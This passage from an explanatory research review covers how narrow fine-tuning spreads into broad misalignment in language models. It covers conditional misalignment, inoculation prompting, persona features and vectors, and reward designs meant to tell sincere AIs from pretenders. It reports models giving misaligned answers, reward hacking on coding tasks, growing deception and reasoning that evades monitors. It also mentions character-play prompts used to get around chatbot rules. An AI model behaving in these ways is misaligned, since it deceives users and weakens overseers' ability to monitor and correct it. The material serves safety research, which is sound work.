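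Agreement with users' bad ideas was an exception. It appeared about as often outside the training domain as inside it, whichever layers the researchers trained. Nobody has explained why depth matters for unsafe advice but not for this. The researchers also induced unsafe advice by adding a direction to the network's activity. This worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no steady trend with depth, which is some evidence against the idea that the early layers are responsible for general traits.

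Training only late layers may also limit the spread of useful behaviour. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, the slope between its scores on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text was again lower for later layers. A developer who wants honesty learned in one setting to carry over to all others would need a higher slope.

### Misbehaviour in contexts that resemble training

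Most of these forecasts come from models trained only on the bad behaviour. In practice, bad examples are usually mixed with many good ones, which changes how the behaviour spreads. The model behaves well on standard questions but misbehaves broadly when a prompt resembles the bad part of its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

Mixing 10% good data into GPT-4o's training set seems to have broken the relation between misalignment in coding-like contexts and misalignment elsewhere. After training on insecure code alone, GPT-4o's misalignment rates were about 65% in coding-like contexts and 20% elsewhere. A probit line through that point with a slope of 0.6 predicts that a model with a rate of 25% in coding-like contexts would have a rate of about 7% elsewhere. The models trained on 90% insecure code reached 25% under the Python template but stayed below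 0.4% without it. This comparison is rough, because Mukherjee and colleagues measured their slopes on other models and subjects.

Removing more of the bad data reduced misalignment surprisingly little. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python template, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time, compared with 43.3% at the higher share. Some misalignment remained even at 5%. The trend also did not hold for every question. When a user offered to grant one wish, GPT-4o's answers were worse at some intermediate shares of insecure code than at higher ones, and additional training runs confirmed that this was not chance.

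Good examples worked better when they came after the insecure code than when they were mixed in with it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chat answers. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on standard questions and to 0.41% under the Python template. That is far below the rate for any of the larger mixtures, though the original model gave no misaligned answers in either setting.

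Someone who knows that the training data included insecure code can test the model with Python templates, but a developer who doesn't know which examples were bad is unlikely to guess the cue, and there are too many possible cues to test them all. Predicting where a behaviour will appear therefore depends on records of what the training data contained and in what form. OpenAI needed the same kind of records to trace the goblins.

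### How much of inoculation is a change of context

The same effect complicates the evidence for inoculation prompting, because the added instruction is present in training but missing from the tests. If the unwanted behaviour disappears in the tests, the instruction may have changed what the model learned from that behaviour, as Tan and colleagues propose. But the model may also have learned to show everything it was taught only when a fixed instruction is present, whatever the instruction says.

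Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this by training models with irrelevant instructions. One stated that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise, and another told the model that it was a perfume designer in New York. In five of seven set-ups based on the two original inoculation studies, at least some irrelevant instructions noticeably weakened a trained trait at test time. For models trained on insecure code, training under one neutral system prompt and testing under another was enough to reduce emergent misalignment. In the test with Spanish and capital letters, however, irrelevant instructions made both habits spread more. The results from the remaining set-up were inconclusive.

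They also found that inoculation could suppress traits it was meant to leave alone. In one case, they trained a model on playful answers in French, with an instruction to be playful but none to use French. The trained model later used much less French as well. When the researchers used thousands of rewordings of the instruction, so that no fixed phrase marked the training prompts, most of the French came back and the answers became only slightly more playful. In most of the other set-ups, rewording brought back the unwanted trait too.

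If an instruction already makes the model behave exactly as the training examples do, the model has almost nothing left to learn and stays as it was. This would look like successful inoculation, but the model would not have learned anything wanted either.

Riché and Warncke used smaller models than some of the original studies and ran each condition once, so individual comparisons are uncertain. They conclude that a change of context explains part of the published effects, though how much varies between set-ups, and that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds. They recommend that researchers include irrelevant instructions as a control and use different prompts for training and testing in every condition, including the baseline.

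*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports the view that the content of the instruction matters. In three models with 6.9 billion weights, a strong inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%, a larger reduction than placebo prompts achieved. Some of the protection remained when the researchers kept the instruction in place at test time, so a change of context between training and testing can't explain all of it.

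Even after genuine inoculation, some ordinary prompts can still trigger misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers under system prompts that asked for nothing bad, such as one describing a maximally truth-seeking AI. The original model and one trained on secure code did not. Nothing in the wording of these two prompts suggests that the second would trigger behaviour learned under the first.

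The model's internal state may predict which prompts bring back a behaviour better than the prompts' wording does. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that a prompt was more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if it put the network into a state similar to the one the inoculation prompt had produced. A network may represent a request and its opposite in similar ways, which might explain why an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring back the Hitler persona. Developers could compute this similarity for thousands of candidate prompts, as with Zhao and colleagues' distance, and test the closest ones first, provided they still know which instructions they trained with.

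## Can the condition be read from the model or written more clearly?

Prompting a finished model reveals a learned condition only if someone thinks to test for it. Developers can also inspect the network for what training changed, or choose a reward whose condition they could state in a sentence. Research on inspecting networks has moved quickly since 2025, but researchers have mostly looked for characters, whereas Jermyn's example was about worlds. The case for choosing such a reward rests more on arithmetic than on experiments.

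### Comparing a network before and after training

At each layer, a network's activity on a token is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number in the list seldom means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained program that rewrites the list as a sum of a few features from a very large stock:

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢ · dᵢ.

Here h is the activity, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is how active that feature is. For any one token, nearly all the aᵢ are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

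Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after narrow training that made it broadly misaligned. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and ranked about 2.1 million features by how much their average activity had risen. Fine-tuning also changes many features unrelated to misbehaviour, so they tested 1,000 candidates by steering, adding α · dᵢ to the activity at every token while the model writes. They looked for features that made the original model misaligned when α was positive and made the fine-tuned models behave better when α was negative, and studied the ten strongest.

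The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It is also active on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving the chatbot a character to play. In their comparison, the feature's rise in activity after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, which is relevant to Jermyn's question. A model trained on bad advice could have learned that the Assistant means harm, or that it is joking. Models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement instead. The active features therefore gave some indication of which lesson a model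 had learned, although this comparison used only one training run per dataset.

Fine-tuning also weakens features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of these made misaligned models behave well again. Weakening the same features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. Losing part of the usual Assistant may therefore allow another character to appear without determining which one.

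### Signs that come before the behaviour

The toxic persona feature can rise before a model visibly misbehaves. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared on their test questions when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already clearly more active at 5% in both cases. Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on 5% insecure code still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training data, so the early rise may reflect misbehavior that the model has learned but that ordinary questions don't elicit.

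The feature's activation also rose in a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. This is encouraging because Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature for its link to a different kind of misbehaviour.

It is harder for this approach to find a problem nobody has thought of. When the researchers ranked features by how much they rose on the fine-tuning data, without using any misalignment questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Someone reading that list might well have become suspicious. But the training was short and had one dominant side effect, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. A full RLHF run changes far more, so the relevant features could be much further down the list.

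Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes a way to check data before training on it. A persona vector v is the model's average activity when it shows a trait minus its average activity when it does not. For each training example, developers can compute

score = ( h(training answer) − h(model's own answer) ) · v,

where both answers respond to the same prompt. A high score flags an example that would pull the model towards the trait. The comparison with the model's own answer matters because some prompts bring out the trait anyway. Developers still have to name the trait first, so a vector for malice would not have warned OpenAI about goblins.

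### A direction for a reckless speaker

If a model selects among characters it already represents, researchers should be able to find the relevant one before any bad training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed each answer in a set twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in the model's activity reflected how it represented the speaker.

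Nadaf summarised these differences in each of four unrelated domains, including code and sports, with a set of four directions called a subspace. The overlap between domains was 0.51 on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The model evidently distinguished reckless from cautious speakers internally in much the same way whatever the subject.

Nadaf ran two experiments to test whether the shared subspace contributes to broad misalignment. In the first, Nadaf removed it from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. In the second, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, which had received no bad training. Misalignment rose as the subspace was added more strongly, reaching 45.4% while the answers stayed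 coherent. Adding a random direction of equal strength had no such effect.

This is strong evidence that the internal distinction existed before the bad training and that the broad misalignment depended on that distinction, although the result comes from a single model. It is weaker evidence of where the distinction came from, because Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already gone through assistant training.

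In the first result, the model with the subspace removed also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. Its score for giving such advice fell from 0.90 to 0. The intervention may have removed its ability to represent any reckless speaker, leaving it unable to learn from examples of one. A developer who wanted to keep a trained skill while blocking its side effects would need a more selective method, such as the penalty on changes to the default persona or the later-layer training described earlier.

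The timing of the removal made a large difference. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. In a separate test, Nadaf edited the subspace out of a model's weights, but the usual dose still brought the behaviour back, and about 97% of the structure re-formed in the same place.

Training against a reading can also make it less reliable. Nadaf cites work in which a penalty on a trait's direction failed because the network came to represent the trait along other directions. In another experiment, steering a smaller model away from a misaligned persona during training raised its misalignment from 24% to 51%. Developers who use a feature to monitor a model may therefore do better to keep it out of the training objective.

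Nadaf also tried to forecast the outcome from the first training update. That update's effect on the probability of misaligned answers predicted how far those probabilities moved later, with a correlation of almost 0.8 across groups of prompts. But ordinary chat data shifted the probabilities in the same direction as insecure code, and by slightly more. The forecast mostly showed which questions had answers that were easy to shift, so it would be a poor way to distinguish bad data from good.

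### Villains on the web

The texts that activate a persona feature may show what the network learned it from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such texts using four open models. For each, they compared a version trained on harmful advice with one trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out.

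Steering with 25 of 126 selected features caused misalignment. The 126 were chosen because their descriptions suggested harmful, deceptive or sarcastic characters, or the safe behaviour that such characters lack. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning that model. Features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never caused misalignment. How much a feature had changed did not predict whether steering with it would work, so a large change does not prove that a feature is important.

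Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 of the harmful features. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation. Others varied in subject but shared a mocking or cynical tone. The researchers did not have the models' training data, and a document can activate a feature without having taught it. The search therefore shows only what sort of text might have taught the models these features.

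The team selected 1,000 documents for a feature, cleaned them up and paired each with a suitable user request. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on these pairs produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and the run that reached this rate also made 32% of answers incoherent. When another language model used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, fine-tuning on those raised misalignment to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Similar pairs based on random documents gave 4.0%. So the villainous content contributed to misalignment, but only in the synthetic version.

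The persona rule may explain this. An ordinary helpful assistant would provide a page about a villain if someone asked for one, so a villainous answer to a request for advice is much stronger evidence about the speaker's character. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that the synthetic pairs attach an existing persona to the Assistant's role. They could not rule out that something else about machine-written text was responsible, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment with downvoted chemistry answers suggests that human-written answers to questions can also cause some misalignment.

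### Turning activity into words

Reasoning models sometimes name the character they have adopted. Wang and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's o3-mini with a reward for wrong answers, each in one subject, and the models became misaligned on other subjects. The original model often referred to itself as ChatGPT in its written reasoning, while the retrained models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". This evidence is useful because each answer in training received only a numerical score, and the models had no example of a bad character to copy.

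However, written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A reward can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning.

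Other tools translate the activity itself. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in activity at a middle layer would affect the words the model later produces, and uses these estimates to list the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in an informal research note in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that fits separate estimates to different kinds of activity and discards the ones that give poor readings. This version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. For a cheerful story, such a tool might list "censor" at a point where the text mentions no censor.

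Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a complete account of how networks work, which has proved difficult. According to Lindsey, the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Translating a network's activity into text has turned out to be tractable, and Anthropic uses monitors based on it in production, but its team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

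### Telling kinder people from restricted text

Nadaf's method could be adapted to Jermyn's example. Researchers would have the base model read the same cheerful texts twice, once after a note that people have become kinder and once after a note that the law forbids gloomy writing. The average difference in the model's activity would give a direction from one explanation to the other. They would then compare the model's activity before and after sentiment training on prompts that are not cheerful, such as the opening of a story in which a stranger drops a wallet. A shift along that direction would suggest that training had changed more than the model's tone.

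Besides finding a shift, researchers would need to remove each explanation and see what happens to the stories, since Vetter and colleagues found that large changes can have little effect. In the first model from the earlier three-world example, deleting the kind world lowers the chance that the strangers help each other from 0.54 to about 0.25, while deleting the censored world raises it only to 0.56. In the model with the two small priors swapped, deleting the censored world raises the chance from 0.15 to about 0.38. If neither deletion changed a real model's stories, the model might have learned only to write cheerfully, or it might have adopted an explanation that nobody had tested.

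Researchers would need to calibrate the method on models whose interpretation of the condition is already known. They could train one model on documents about a kinder society and another on documents about censorship, then train both to write equally cheerful prose. If the method couldn't tell these two models apart, researchers would have no reason to trust it on a model whose interpretation is unknown.

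In principle, the same approach could distinguish a helpful AI from one that only pretends to be. But a direction extracted from prompts about a pretender might reflect how the model represents pretenders in fiction. Researchers don't know whether a model that was itself hiding a goal would have the same kind of activity, and they would probably have to train one deliberately to find out.

Hubinger and colleagues hoped for tools that directly change a model's picture of the world, for example by making it predict a world with no other AIs. Such a tool would set the model's belief, while prompts and rewards can only supply evidence for it. Nadaf's injection of a reckless speaker is a crude step in that direction, although it changes a speaker's character rather than a fact about the world.

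### Rewards that state a probability

The alternative is to start with a clearer condition. Hubinger and colleagues propose asking people for the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property, and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. The result then matches Bayes' rule exactly at β = 1, as in the earlier example of inoffensive text.

Suppose judges estimate a 5% chance that the complaint is positive, a 50% chance for the report and a 95% chance for the note. The rewards are the natural logarithms of these probabilities.

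| Text | Prior | Judged chance | Reward | Result at β = 1 | Result at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 60% | 5% | −3.00 | 10.9% | practically 0 |
| Report | 30% | 50% | −0.69 | 54.5% | below 0.01% |
| Note | 10% | 95% | −0.05 | 34.5% | above 99.99% |

Multiplying each text's prior chance by its judged chance of being positive and adding the results gives 0.275, the chance that a text from the starting model would count as positive. At β = 0.05, the model behaves as though twenty independent judges had all called the text positive. The clear meaning therefore requires a much heavier penalty than some current training code uses.

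Conditioning on a real event also limits the damage a mistaken judge can do. If the event has probability P under the starting model, no text can become more than 1/P times as likely. Here the limit is about 3.6, so a garbled text that the model writes once in a billion samples would still appear fewer than four times in a billion, even if the judges were certain it was positive.

When a probability isn't available, Hubinger and colleagues recommend at least bounding the reward to cap the size of the update. But with a penalty as weak as β = 0.05, the cap is too high to give much protection.

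Both proposals specify how much evidence a reward represents, and the first also specifies the event. Neither explains why the event happened, so even a perfectly calibrated judge of positivity would not favour the kind world over the censored one.

One way round this is to ask the judge about the explanation itself. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text comes from the kind world, Bayes' rule gives

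π₀(x) · P(kind | x) / P(kind) = π₀(x | kind),

so at β = 1 the optimum is what the model would write if it knew that the world was kind. In the three-worlds example, the strangers start with a 30.6% chance of helping each other. A judge with the same beliefs as the model would give the kind world a probability of 3.7% after a story in which they do and 1.1% after one in which they don't. Training on those judgements moves the chance of a helping story to exactly 60%, the figure for the kind world.

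People could hardly make such judgements reliably. A judge who rounded both numbers to 2% would give every story the same reward, and the model would not change. The method also works only if the judge shares the model's beliefs about how the world and its texts are connected, and this becomes less likely as models learn more than people know.

### Asking for a rating

Developers can also state the condition in the text instead of using a reward. A decision transformer learns to predict the score an output will get before it predicts the output. A developer then writes the desired score first and lets the model continue. The marker for "good" that Korbak attached to training documents is a simple version of the same idea.

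For a yes-or-no rating, this has the same target distribution as using the logarithm of a judged probability as the reward at β = 1. With the judgements above, a model asked for a positive text would write the note 34.5% of the time. This method doesn't require choosing a penalty weight, and the model has less reason to repeat one high-scoring answer, because it is trained to reproduce the whole range of texts that received the rating. However, learning is harder, since the model has to predict the badly rated texts as well.

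Those bad texts also help explain why the other texts are cheerful. A sentiment reward makes gloomy writing disappear from the model's output during training without showing why. If gloomy texts remain in the training data at their usual frequency, with low ratings attached, cheerful texts follow a high rating because somebody rated them highly, and the data gives no evidence that people are kinder or that censors are at work. The rating provides a narrow explanation, much as an instruction does in inoculation prompting.

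Hubinger and colleagues like that this lets a developer choose how high a score to request. The developer can request a score that good human work regularly achieves, instead of the highest possible. If 5% of texts receive that score, no text becomes more than twenty times as likely as before, which leaves less room for outputs that exploit the raters' mistakes. The same control is risky if used carelessly, because someone can request a score far above any in the data. The model must then predict what sort of text would receive that score, and may attempt text that requires abilities it lacks.

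A high rating can still have several causes. A rater may have liked an answer because it was correct or because it flattered them, and the model will reproduce both kinds of answer in the proportions found in the data. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that training a model to predict labelled data is not necessarily as safe as ordinary pre-training. If the model itself wrote the labelled texts, it may learn to predict what an AI would write to get a high score, which brings back the problem of an AI that only pretends to be helpful.

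### Adding text about good AIs

When no reward can separate two interpretations of the condition, developers can still shift the base model's prior by changing its pre-training data. Tice and colleagues' pre-training experiment, described earlier, is the main evidence that this works.

Training a model on plain statements about an assistant can directly change how the model behaves. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model was trained on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When later told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Developers may therefore be able to write some of the condition in ordinary language, including parts that no reward could check, such as why an assistant is honest when nobody is watching.

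Vetter and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful about the form such text takes. Human-written documents about villains did little to make assistants villainous, so stories about admirable machines might also do little if developers add them late, as fine-tuning data. Tice and colleagues added their text during pre-training, when a model is still learning what AIs are like. The Pangolin statements also named the character whose behaviour they changed, whereas a story about some other machine does not.

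Examples of AIs behaving well shift the odds between readings without ruling any out. Suppose a base model assigns an AI that pretends to be helpful one-hundredth the probability of a sincere one, and extra text makes sincere AIs three times as prominent. The odds against the pretender then rise from 100:1 to at most 300:1. Good behavior also partly fits a pretender, since many fictional machines behave impeccably until late in the plot. Text that shows an AI acting honestly when it could have deceived people without being caught should do more, because a pretender would have acted differently.
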